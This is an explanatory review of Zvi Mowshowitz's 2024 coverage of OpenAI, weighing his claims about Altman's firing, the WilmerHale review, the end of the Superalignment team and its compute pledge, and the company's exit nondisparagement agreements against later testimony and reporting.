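# Zvi Mowshowitz's 2024 Coverage of OpenAI's Safety Departures, Nondisparagement Agreements and Governance

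## The newsletter, Altman's firing and the March 2024 review

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer and a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. His newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, is mostly about artificial intelligence and regularly covers OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future (existential risk), and he openly judges AI companies largely by how seriously they take that danger. In *OpenAI #16: A History and a Proposal* (2026), he wrote that he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, to avoid both bias and the appearance of it.

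Mowshowitz's weekly roundups collect dozens of short items of AI news. He covers bigger events in separate posts, often many thousands of words long. His series of single-subject posts on OpenAI began the weekend the company fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Later posts rely on the conclusions of earlier ones, so a mistake in the first could carry through the series.

Mowshowitz does little original reporting. He quotes newspapers, official statements and social media at length and adds his own interpretation. When OpenAI named three new directors in March 2024, he researched them only by asking several language models and his Twitter followers, and he learned almost nothing. A year later he pasted a newspaper article about the firing into Anthropic's chatbot Claude, asked whether the firing had been justified, and reported that Claude agreed with him. A reader commented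 that such a prompt would get a yes whatever the article contained, which seems right.

The long quotations let readers check Mowshowitz's interpretation against the source. They are less useful for spotting a source with little evidence behind it, or a single leak that reaches him by two routes and looks like two separate leaks.

### The firing of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later set up a for-profit company to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it could put that mission ahead of business interests. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The board could also dismiss the chief executive.

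On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher in AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. Publicly they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and they gave no examples. Around 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter in protest, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and on 21 November the board agreed to bring him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

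Mowshowitz decided within days that Altman's firing had been a fight over who controlled the board. Three of Altman's allies had left the board and not been replaced, so its balance was delicate. In October Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. On Mowshowitz's account, Altman tried to use the article to force her out, and in doing so misled directors about what other directors had said. They found out and concluded that they could not supervise someone who misled them. Mowshowitz dismissed the then-popular story that people afraid of AI had fired Altman to slow the technology down.

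Toner's resignation statement, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI: Altman Returns* (2023), fits his theory, though she was a party to the dispute. She said the decision to fire Altman concerned the board's ability to supervise the company, and she denied any wish to slow its work.

The returning leadership promised an independent review. Mowshowitz had doubts from the start. He found Taylor's wording weak and thought it raised the odds that the new board would never get a true explanation, or would never share one.

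### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that the review was over and published a summary a few paragraphs long. WilmerHale had examined more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors and company executives.

According to the summary, the firing followed from "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between the old board and Altman. WilmerHale found that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, and that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers. The directors had moved fast, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to answer. They had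 not expected to destabilise the company. They had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Those findings are narrower than much of the coverage suggested. WilmerHale described why the directors acted, but did not certify in anything OpenAI published that the company's safety practices or finances were sound. It found that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal but that the board was entitled to dismiss him, which leaves open whether doing so was a good idea. Mandaro, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman and Adds Three Other Directors* that the board said the investigation had exonerated him. Taylor told reporters that the firm had found no evidence of financial or safety wrongdoing. Mowshowitz opened his post by saying the inquiry had found no wrongdoing anywhere, which is more favorable to Altman than the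 summary is.

OpenAI announced four directors the same day. Altman returned to the board, and three people joined for the first time: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician and former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. They joined D'Angelo, Summers and Taylor on what was now a seven-member board. Fortune (2024) reported that Brockman was also rejoining, but he was not among the directors OpenAI announced. The company also promised a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

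### "Probably not real"

Mowshowitz responded on 12 March with *OpenAI: The Board Expands* (2024), arguing that the investigation was probably not a real one. He thought the new board wanted the affair to go away quietly and would have acted only on evidence too blatant to ignore.

His main evidence came from the Washington Post, where one person interviewed by WilmerHale said the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. Mowshowitz reasoned that if the complaint against Altman is that he manipulates and undermines people who cross him, an investigator who wants the truth has to protect witnesses. He also quoted Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who follows OpenAI closely. Gwern had heard the same about confidentiality, and also that the inquiry was limited to the firing. OpenAI also showed no sign of publishing the report.

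Mowshowitz's point about confidentiality is a good one if true, but it rests on one anonymous interviewee plus Gwern's unnamed informants, who may be the same person. It also applies more to employees than to the former directors. Employees had strong reason to keep quiet because Sam Altman was their boss again. The former directors had already lost their seats, and Toner and McCauley said publicly that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. So WilmerHale heard the central accusation from the people who had acted on it, but it may have missed corroboration from inside the company.

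The evidence on the review's scope conflicts. WilmerHale's assignment was narrow, to review the events around the firing, but OpenAI's summary also mentions "additional issues" that the firm identified itself. Outsiders cannot tell what those were. Companies often withhold such reports, partly because publication can waive legal privilege. People cannot take reassurance from a report they haven't seen, but OpenAI's decision to withhold it is poor evidence that the lawyers never did the work.

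I̶n̶ the end the exhibits support a weaker claim than Mowshowitz's heading: outsiders had no good reason to rely on the review.

Mowshowitz partly conceded this later in the piece, where he called the investigation only "mostly fake". Gwern had persuaded him that Altman could not have known until late on that the investigation was harmless, since Taylor and Summers would have hidden their intentions either way.

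His complaint about the new directors is better supported, because it doesn't depend on inside knowledge. None of the three newcomers had a technical background in AI or, as far as he could find, any recorded opinion on existential risk. The old board had included Sutskever, Brockman and Toner, but nobody on the new one, except possibly D'Angelo, could check Altman's technical claims or risk assessments. Mowshowitz thinks a board's main jobs are to decide whether to fire the chief executive and to choose its own successors, and he expected these busy people to let Altman run the company day to day as he liked. He wanted the board to include at least one independent technical expert and one strong advocate on existential risk. He granted that the newcomers had no known close ties to Altman and had the public standing the old directors lacked, so they might be hard to control in another crisis.

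Mowshowitz was more divided about Altman than the heading about the investigation suggests. "By all reports, you cannot trust what this man tells you," he wrote, and he still believed that Altman had lied to directors to gain control of the board, which he considered sufficient grounds for dismissal. He also pointed to Altman's ownership of OpenAI's venture fund and his plan to raise trillions of dollars for chips. The chip plan suggested that Altman did not believe OpenAI's argument that it was safer to build AGI early, before the world had a large stock of chips that would let AI advance suddenly.

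But Mowshowitz liked Altman's writing, credited him with engaging seriously with existential risk, and said he would take Altman "in a heartbeat" over the heads of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral, a list that does not include Anthropic's chief executive.

### Murati's role and Gwern's forecasts

Just before OpenAI released the summary, the New York Times reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had helped bring about the firing. According to the paper's anonymous sources, she took concerns about Altman to some of the directors in October 2023. She said he would charm people into supporting him and undermine them if they did not. Sutskever raised similar concerns, and some directors feared that both would quit.

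Murati denied it, writing to her staff that she had never reached out to the board about Altman. She said that individual directors had come to her, that she had given them only feedback Altman had already heard, and that she had fought the firing "aggressively".

Mowshowitz thought both versions could be literally true, with the newspaper choosing accurate details to create a misleading impression. He found it hard to believe that the Times story was the central explanation, because a board afraid of losing Murati and Sutskever would not fix the problem by losing Altman and probably Brockman too. He also noticed that the article left out Toner. He gave particular weight to Altman's own statement, in which Altman apologized for how he had treated a former director whom he believed to be harming OpenAI. Altman did not name the director, but Mowshowitz thought he meant Toner and took the apology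 as near-confirmation that the quarrel with her had mattered.

Gwern read the Times article as a parting shot from the losing side, and attached numbers to the prediction that Altman had won.

| Gwern's forecast, March 2024 | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Altman still chief executive on 1 June | 85% | Yes |
| New board includes Altman | 60% | Yes |
| Sutskever leaves or has a clearly smaller role by year-end | 90% | Yes, left in May |
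| Murati leaves or has a clearly smaller role by year-end | 75% | Yes, left in September |
| Full WilmerHale report stays unpublished | 85% | Still unpublished in April 2026 |
| Serious work on chip factories continues | 75% | Too vague to score |
| Microsoft's observer seat on the board gains a vote | 25% | No |

The Brier score, a standard way to grade such forecasts, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Gwern's six gradable forecasts score about 0.06, which is very good, but most of them depended on Altman winning, so getting all six right is less impressive than it looks. The forecast about Murati would also have come true whether Altman pushed her out or she simply wanted to leave.

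### What later evidence did to the theory

In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned the venture fund, and that after her article appeared he had lied to other directors to get her removed. The last claim was central to Mowshowitz's theory, and Toner had now made it on the record.

Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal published the fullest journalistic account in March 2025. Mowshowitz reviewed it in *OpenAI #12: Battle of the Board Redux* (2025) and declared that it confirmed his own account. It did confirm his account of the manoeuvre against Toner. Hagey reported that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner gone, and that McCauley had said no such thing. Hagey also reported that Altman claimed a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but that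 Toner found it had approved only one.

But Hagey's account also put Murati close to the centre of events, as the source of much of the directors' evidence. A year earlier, Mowshowitz had resisted a version that centred on her and Sutskever. By 2025 he was describing the motive for the firing as a long list of "ordinary CEO misbehaviors", the worst being the lie about Toner. This was broader than his earlier explanation of a fight for the board, and he did not really acknowledge the change.

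He also insisted that the only remaining possibilities were that the directors had a duty to fire Altman or that they were lying about what happened. A third possibility is that they sincerely believed things nobody had checked, and later sworn testimony made this plausible. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its charitable mission, and his lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (2025) shows that Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought Altman should be fired. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Several of the episodes involved other executives, and Sutskever had not spoken to any of those he was asked about. He said that it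 "didn't occur" to him and that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

The deposition also conflicts with the order of events in Mowshowitz's theory. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, since well before Toner's article, but had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. He also thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the article, and at one point he had supported removing Toner. The balance of the board did matter, as Mowshowitz said from the beginning, but it gave Sutskever an opportunity to act rather than a reason. The attempt to remove Toner seems to have aggravated the conflict rather than started it.

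Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and Murati's recorded testimony filled part of the gap that Sutskever had left. She said that Altman told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the internal safety board, and when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered no (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Her answer confirmed an item in Sutskever's memo, for which she had been the source.

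But Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. This partly supports both her 2024 denial and Mowshowitz's guess that the denial and the Times report could both be true. The denial is harder to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony, reported in Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

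The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* reports Toner's testimony that the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. In March 2024, Sutskever's lawyer had denied that he approached the board about Altman. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty and candour, rather than a single decisive act, according to the live coverage by Robertson and Lopatto (2026).

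Altman rejected the charge. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he called the firing an "incredible betrayal", as Quartz (2026) reported. The witnesses Murati and Sutskever had interests of their own. Both now run competing AI companies, though Sutskever also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, which gave him a strong reason not to damage it. Musk's lawyers used this testimony to attack Altman's credibility, but the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about what OpenAI owed Musk and its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

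WilmerHale and Mowshowitz had agreed all along that the firing was not about safety. The testimony supports them insofar as no witness described a plan to slow the technology, but it also shows that concerns about honesty and safety overlapped. Two of the best-documented complaints concern what Altman said about safety reviews. Sutskever, at least, saw dishonesty in a leader as a safety problem, telling the court that Altman's conduct was not conducive to creating safe AGI.

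The trial record adds little about the review itself. Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that the investigators had interviewed him. He said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but had been too removed from the process to judge its integrity. He also believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. In April 2026, Mowshowitz again called the investigation "mostly fake" and complained that it had never produced a public report.

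## Sutskever, Leike and the end of Superalignment, May 2024

In July 2023, four months before the board fired Altman, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems, but the team lasted ten months.

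Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, the day after OpenAI released its model GPT-4o. He praised the company's leaders and said he was confident they would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Altman called him a dear friend and named Jakub Pachocki the new chief scientist. Leike announced his departure with only the words "I resigned."

Sutskever's farewell is hard to take at face value now that he has testified to spending a year gathering evidence against Altman. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return and had no access to the team's research, although other outlets had described him as leading the team remotely. If Kahn's sources are right, Superalignment lost one of its two leaders half a year before he resigned.

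### Leike's explanation and OpenAI's reply

Leike gave his reasons on 17 May, without mentioning Altman. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities "for quite some time", and they had reached a breaking point. His team had sometimes struggled to get compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, and he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

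Altman at first replied that Leike was right and there was a lot more to do. The next day he and Greg Brockman published a longer answer that cited OpenAI's record of warning about AGI, its work to make GPT-4 safe to release, and its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling catastrophic risks from new models. They also said it would be fine if safety work delayed future releases. They did not mention Superalignment or its compute.

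Mowshowitz thought the first reply was graceful and the second was empty. He asked GPT-4o to find anything in the second reply that OpenAI had not already said, and by the end of the conversation no new points remained. That test is a bit unfair, since a company can answer a critic by restating its position. Kahn read the reply as preferring to test models under development over doing theoretical work on future ones, but that position didn't answer Leike's complaint about compute.

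OpenAI had meanwhile told the Superalignment team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company described this as integrating the work more deeply into its research teams, and said the change had begun "weeks ago". If so, the reorganisation started before either leader announced his exit and may have been part of what Leike was objecting to. Gizmodo (2024) reported that John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models, but without a dedicated team.

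### The argument of "OpenAI: Exodus"

Mowshowitz published *OpenAI: Exodus* on 20 May. He started from the premise that leaving OpenAI is a costly signal, meaning an act that gives outsiders information because it requires a sacrifice. He conceded that the departures of Sutskever and Leike alone would prove little. They might have left because of the November fight, or Sutskever might have had an exciting project and taken Leike with him. But he counted seven safety researchers who had left within six months, and OpenAI had lost earlier safety leaders too.

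Mowshowitz argued that most departing employees' silence was not reassuring, because OpenAI's exit agreements forbade criticism. Leike did speak out, saying that OpenAI neglected safety and denied his team the compute it needed. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's culture had become "toxic" to people working on long-term safety. To explain why, he cited Sigal Samuel of Vox, whose anonymous sources said that safety-minded staff had gradually lost faith in Altman. Mowshowitz worried that Altman was using power plays to force them out.

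One commenter objected that people who really expected a catastrophe would break their agreements rather than post cryptic messages. Mowshowitz replied that someone who thought OpenAI was about to destroy humanity would probably speak out, but his concern was that the company would handle AGI badly at some unknown future date. An employee with that fear has no obvious moment to give up their savings by speaking out. A quiet resignation is about what one would expect from such an employee, but also from someone who is simply tired of the job.

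### Seven out of how many?

Mowshowitz compared the seven departures he counted with a Superalignment team of about 20, a figure he took from a 2023 interview with Leike on the podcast 80,000 Hours. Not all seven had belonged to the team, so the comparison does not show that a third of it had left.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | How they left | Public reason by 20 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Superalignment co-lead | Resigned, May | A new project |
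| Jan Leike | Superalignment co-lead | Resigned, May | Neglect of safety |
| William Saunders | Superalignment | Resigned, February | "No comment" |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment | Fired, April | OpenAI alleged a leak |
| Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment research | Fired, April | OpenAI alleged a leak |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | Resigned, April | Lost trust in OpenAI to handle AGI |
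| Ryan Lowe | Worked with Leike, team unclear | Left | None |

Five of the seven worked on Superalignment, which would be a quarter of a 20-person team, but the figure of 20 was out of date. In the same interview, Leike hoped to hire at least ten more people by the end of the year, and Kahn's figure of about 25 at the team's end suggests that it had grown. If the team had 25 to 30 members, it lost between a sixth and a fifth of them. Losing both leaders was still a severe blow, but most of the team stayed until OpenAI dissolved it.

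The two firings also don't fit the costly-signal argument, because Aschenbrenner and Izmailov did not choose to leave. Mowshowitz thought their alleged breach was technical and harmless, and he may be right, but that would make the firings evidence about how managers treated dissent. Of the five who chose to leave, only Leike and Kokotajlo had publicly given safety as the reason. Mowshowitz then added three executives who worked on personnel, social impact and the nonprofit, and inferred that OpenAI's problems extended to ethics in general, but he offered no evidence about why any of the three had left.

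His other statistic is much weaker. He asked three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Advanced) to rank the ten past or current employees who had mattered most to OpenAI's work on AGI safety. He reported that on average over 70 per cent of those named had left, including everyone in each top five, and called this "enemy action". He first listed Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, as having left, but later corrected the mistake and apologised. After the correction, 23 of the 30 places still went to people who had left, so his figure of over 70 per cent remains accurate.

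But the lists covered OpenAI's whole history, and Mowshowitz had no comparison group, such as OpenAI's ten most important engineers since 2015, to show whether a similar share had left. The chatbots could also have picked some people partly for what they did after leaving, such as Dario Amodei, who went on to run Anthropic. They were unreliable about who belonged on the lists, and one included Altman.

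*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) gave a better count in August, quoting Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety across the company and only about 16 remained. The later departures included Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, had resigned on 14 May over concerns that went well beyond Superalignment.

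Kokotajlo had left in April and was a critic of the company, so his numbers are an informed estimate by an interested party. He thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, though he could not speak for all of them. His account supports Mowshowitz's claim of a wider pattern better than any evidence Mowshowitz had in May.

Schulman's departure counts against reading every safety researcher's exit as a protest. He had inherited Leike's responsibilities and left for Anthropic less than three months later, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. But The Independent's *ChatGPT creator quits OpenAI to join arch rival AI startup Anthropic* reported that he also wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". He may have been polite to a company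 he helped to found, but he didn't need to go that far. He didn't stay long at Anthropic either. Fortune (2025) reported the following February that he was joining Mira Murati's new company.

### The promise of 20 per cent

When OpenAI launched Superalignment in July 2023, it promised that over the following four years it would devote a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. The 20 per cent applied to what OpenAI had secured by then, which might or might not include chips it had ordered but not received, and *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave no schedule. The compute was for the problem as a whole, to which OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute", rather than for the new team alone. Leike described it the same way that month in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

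Because the base was fixed, the promised computing capacity would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of capacity in 2023 and set aside 20. If its total doubled every year, it would have 1,600 units in 2027, and the same 20 units would be only 1.25 per cent of them. The promise would therefore become much easier to keep if OpenAI waited.

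In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), Mowshowitz pointed out that compute "secured to date" differed from future compute, but he still called the pledge "a real and meaningful commitment" and far more than anyone had expected.

By 20 May 2024 Mowshowitz was stating as fact that OpenAI had not honoured its compute pledge. His evidence was Leike's remark about struggling for compute and a TechCrunch report in which one unnamed team member said that managers often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised amount. This evidence was thin, but Kahn's article the next day made the case much stronger. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 per cent of the July 2023 total. It drew on an ordinary compute budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between reviews.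 Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and nearly everything in the fourth year.

Later that month Mowshowitz called the promise "a lie" and the idea of a late delivery "Obvious Nonsense". He argued that OpenAI's leaders either could have kept the promise or knew when they made it that they could not. This leaves out the possibility that they meant it in July 2023 and later wanted the chips for something else, in which case they broke the promise but were not lying when they made it.

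The evidence on intent is mixed. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortages got worse after the November crisis, which suggests that priorities changed, while one said they had been there from the beginning. It is hard to believe that OpenAI was planning a huge late delivery, since it refused small requests, never told the team about such a plan and then disbanded the team. Still, on the most literal reading of the promise, OpenAI had until 2027 to deliver and could have done so through other teams. It seems fair to call the promise broken, but calling it a lie goes beyond the evidence. Mowshowitz did both in *OpenAI #16* in April 2026, calling the promise "massively broken" under a heading that said Superalignment "was always fake".

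### Other explanations

Mowshowitz quoted many people who saw the departures differently, though some were closer to his view than he acknowledged. Several thought that OpenAI had become a product company after the success of ChatGPT. Colin Fraser, a data scientist sceptical of the extinction argument, said OpenAI lacked the money for basic research into "science fiction scenarios". Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI could raise capital easily, so a culture clash or political fight was a better explanation. He seems right about money in general, though chips were scarce even for rich companies. He also claimed that Leike had described underinvestment in safety "even on business grounds" over a two-year horizon, but Leike's statement mentions neither business grounds nor a two-year horizon.

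Mowshowitz answered the theory of a personal break after November by pointing to the wider pattern of departures. The personal explanation is still very plausible for Sutskever, who had tried and failed to remove his boss. It is less plausible for Leike, who described a long disagreement about priorities and joined Anthropic rather than following Sutskever to a new project. Kokotajlo told Goldman that his doubts began before the crisis, although the crisis "sort of sealed the deal".

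Others were glad to see the team go because they thought its research was misguided. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and have it help align stronger systems. Mowshowitz had attacked that plan in 2023, arguing that such a system would itself be an AGI and that errors would build up as each system aligned the next. He therefore agreed with much of what these critics said, but he expected the team's work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable model supervises a more capable one, to be useful for the generation of models after GPT-4 even if it failed later. Closing the team therefore looked to him like bad business as well as bad safety policy. He had no evidence that OpenAI disbanded it for scientific reasons, and OpenAI had not offered that explanation.

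Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the urgency. He compared the team to people in 1925 demanding safety rules for near-supersonic airliners, and said that nobody yet had a design for a system smarter than a house cat. Mowshowitz mostly answered with ridicule, summarising LeCun's view as a belief that Claude Opus was dumber than a cat. A better answer was that OpenAI itself, when announcing the team, had warned that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction. LeCun could consistently welcome the team's closure, but OpenAI could not use his argument without disowning its warning from ten months earlier. Timothy Lee, a journalist who was not worried about extinction either, asked whether Altman had changed his mind about the danger or just about the team. Mowshowitz called these good questions, and Altman and Brockman's joint reply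 did not answer them.

The explanation that fits best came from a commenter on the forum thread *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, who described factions within OpenAI: Sutskever and Leike's side wanted Superalignment, and Altman's side supported or tolerated it, perhaps partly for the good publicity. Kahn's sources explain how the team lost arguments over compute: Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win them, and he was gone after November. This explanation matches Mowshowitz's view that leadership and culture were the problem by May 2024, without requiring the project to have been fake from the start.

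### What replaced the team

Some of Superalignment's staff continued similar research on other OpenAI teams, according to Goldman, but the company did not move the staff into a single successor. In May 2024 it created a safety and security committee to advise on major decisions. In September 2024 it added a mission alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam and much smaller than Superalignment, to promote OpenAI's stated mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". The AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI, had already closed in October 2024. OpenAI still employed alignment researchers through 2025 and 2026, and its Safety Systems group worked on the models it released.

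## The exit agreements that forbade criticism of OpenAI

Before Leike spoke out, most people leaving OpenAI had said very little about why. On 17 May 2024, the day he gave his reasons, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper (2024) offered an explanation in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned.

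### How the terms worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units (PPUs), a form of equity that many of them valued above their salaries. The units vested over time, so staff earned them in stages. At most technology companies, employees keep vested equity for good, much like salary already paid.

The papers employees signed on joining OpenAI required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days, or their vested units would fall to zero. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, and Piper found that few people had thought much about this requirement.

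The document that OpenAI sent to departing employees went much further. Its nondisparagement clause barred signers for life from criticising the company, even on the basis of public information. It also included a self-hiding nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which signers could not reveal existed. Anyone who broke these promises was liable for all the damage OpenAI might suffer.

Piper wrote that an ex-employee could breach the agreement by telling a friend that a published OpenAI paper was poor. That may overstate the ban, because the excerpts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, limit it to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A private complaint might not qualify, but few people would risk their savings to test that.

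On 22 May Piper published a second article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases she reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the joining papers allowed 60 days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Mowshowitz noted that the company extended the deadline when people pushed back.

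One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he would be excluded from future tender offers. Because OpenAI was privately owned, these company-run sales were in practice the only way to turn units into cash. OpenAI could therefore make his equity almost useless without canceling it.

### A leaver with $2 million

A hypothetical engineer resigns with $2 million in vested units and $350,000 in other savings. If she signs the exit agreement, she keeps the units and can hope to sell them at the next tender offer, but she can never criticise OpenAI or tell anyone that she promised not to. OpenAI still decides who may sell, so she has a reason to stay on good terms with it even after signing.

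Under the joining papers, she loses her units after 60 days if she refuses to sign. She might sue and win. But even if she puts the chance of losing the units at only one in four, refusing costs her $500,000 on average before legal fees, and losing them would take away 85 per cent of everything she owns. If OpenAI bars her from tender offers instead, she has $2 million on paper that she can't spend.

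A departing employee who refuses to sign also gains less freedom than it might seem. An ordinary confidentiality agreement would still cover most of what she learned at work, so refusing mainly lets her criticise OpenAI using public information. Since she bears the cost of refusing while everyone else gets the benefit of her criticism, she could be quite worried about the company and still sign.

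### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left in April 2024, did not sign the agreement. His equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI: Exodus*. Piper first reported that he had surrendered it. OpenAI later said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, so he seems to have risked the money rather than lost it. He was still bound by ordinary confidentiality.

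Mowshowitz wrote that "until Daniel Kokotajlo everyone signed". This explained how OpenAI could truthfully say that it had never confiscated any equity, since it had never needed to. His source, a person close to the company, made the weaker claim to Piper that they did not know of anyone who had refused before Kokotajlo.

The claim is not true of all former staff. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists several people who said they had not signed, including Geoffrey Irving, Chris Painter and Remco Zwetsloot. Others, such as Evan Hubinger and Cullen O'Keefe, either had not signed or had never received the agreement.

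Most of these cases don't show that anyone had faced Kokotajlo's choice and refused. Piper said that OpenAI never offered Irving the agreement. Zwetsloot left in 2018, and OpenAI didn't start threatening people's equity until 2019. OpenAI did say that it had not taken equity "even when people didn't sign", which suggests that others refused, but it gave no names or dates. Kokotajlo was the first to talk publicly about refusing, though others may have refused before him.

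### What the signatures prove

Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so, and that the exit papers should never have contained the provision. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Two days later, Mowshowitz called this "bullshit." His case then rested on how unusual the terms were. He had asked around and concluded that lawyers do not slip such clauses into contracts without the client's knowledge. Piper's second article later provided documents with executives' names on them.

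| Document | Signed by |
|---|---|
| Incorporation papers for the company holding staff equity, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman |
| Letter telling leavers to sign a release or lose their units | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Exit agreement with the nondisparagement clause and self-hiding NDA | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

The incorporation papers gave OpenAI nearly arbitrary power to cancel former employees' equity, as Business Insider reported, citing Piper's article. They also let the company decide who could take part in tender offers. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know.

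The evidence is strongest against the other executives. Kwon and Yoon stated the threat plainly in their letter. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. But Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI also claimed to have noticed the problem in February and begun updating the papers in April. Lightcap's name was still on documents with this language on 29 April. If the February date is right, OpenAI kept using the terms for more than two months after it knew they were wrong.

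Altman's signature proves that he approved documents that allowed equity to be cancelled, but not that he read the clause or knew how staff were using it against departing employees. Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare for them. Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI: Fallout*, published on 28 May, makes the better argument that Altman cannot have thought so many people were promising lifelong silence for nothing. This argument assumes he knew they were making the promise, which seems likely but isn't shown in any of the documents. His denial is hard to believe, but it has not been proven to be a lie.

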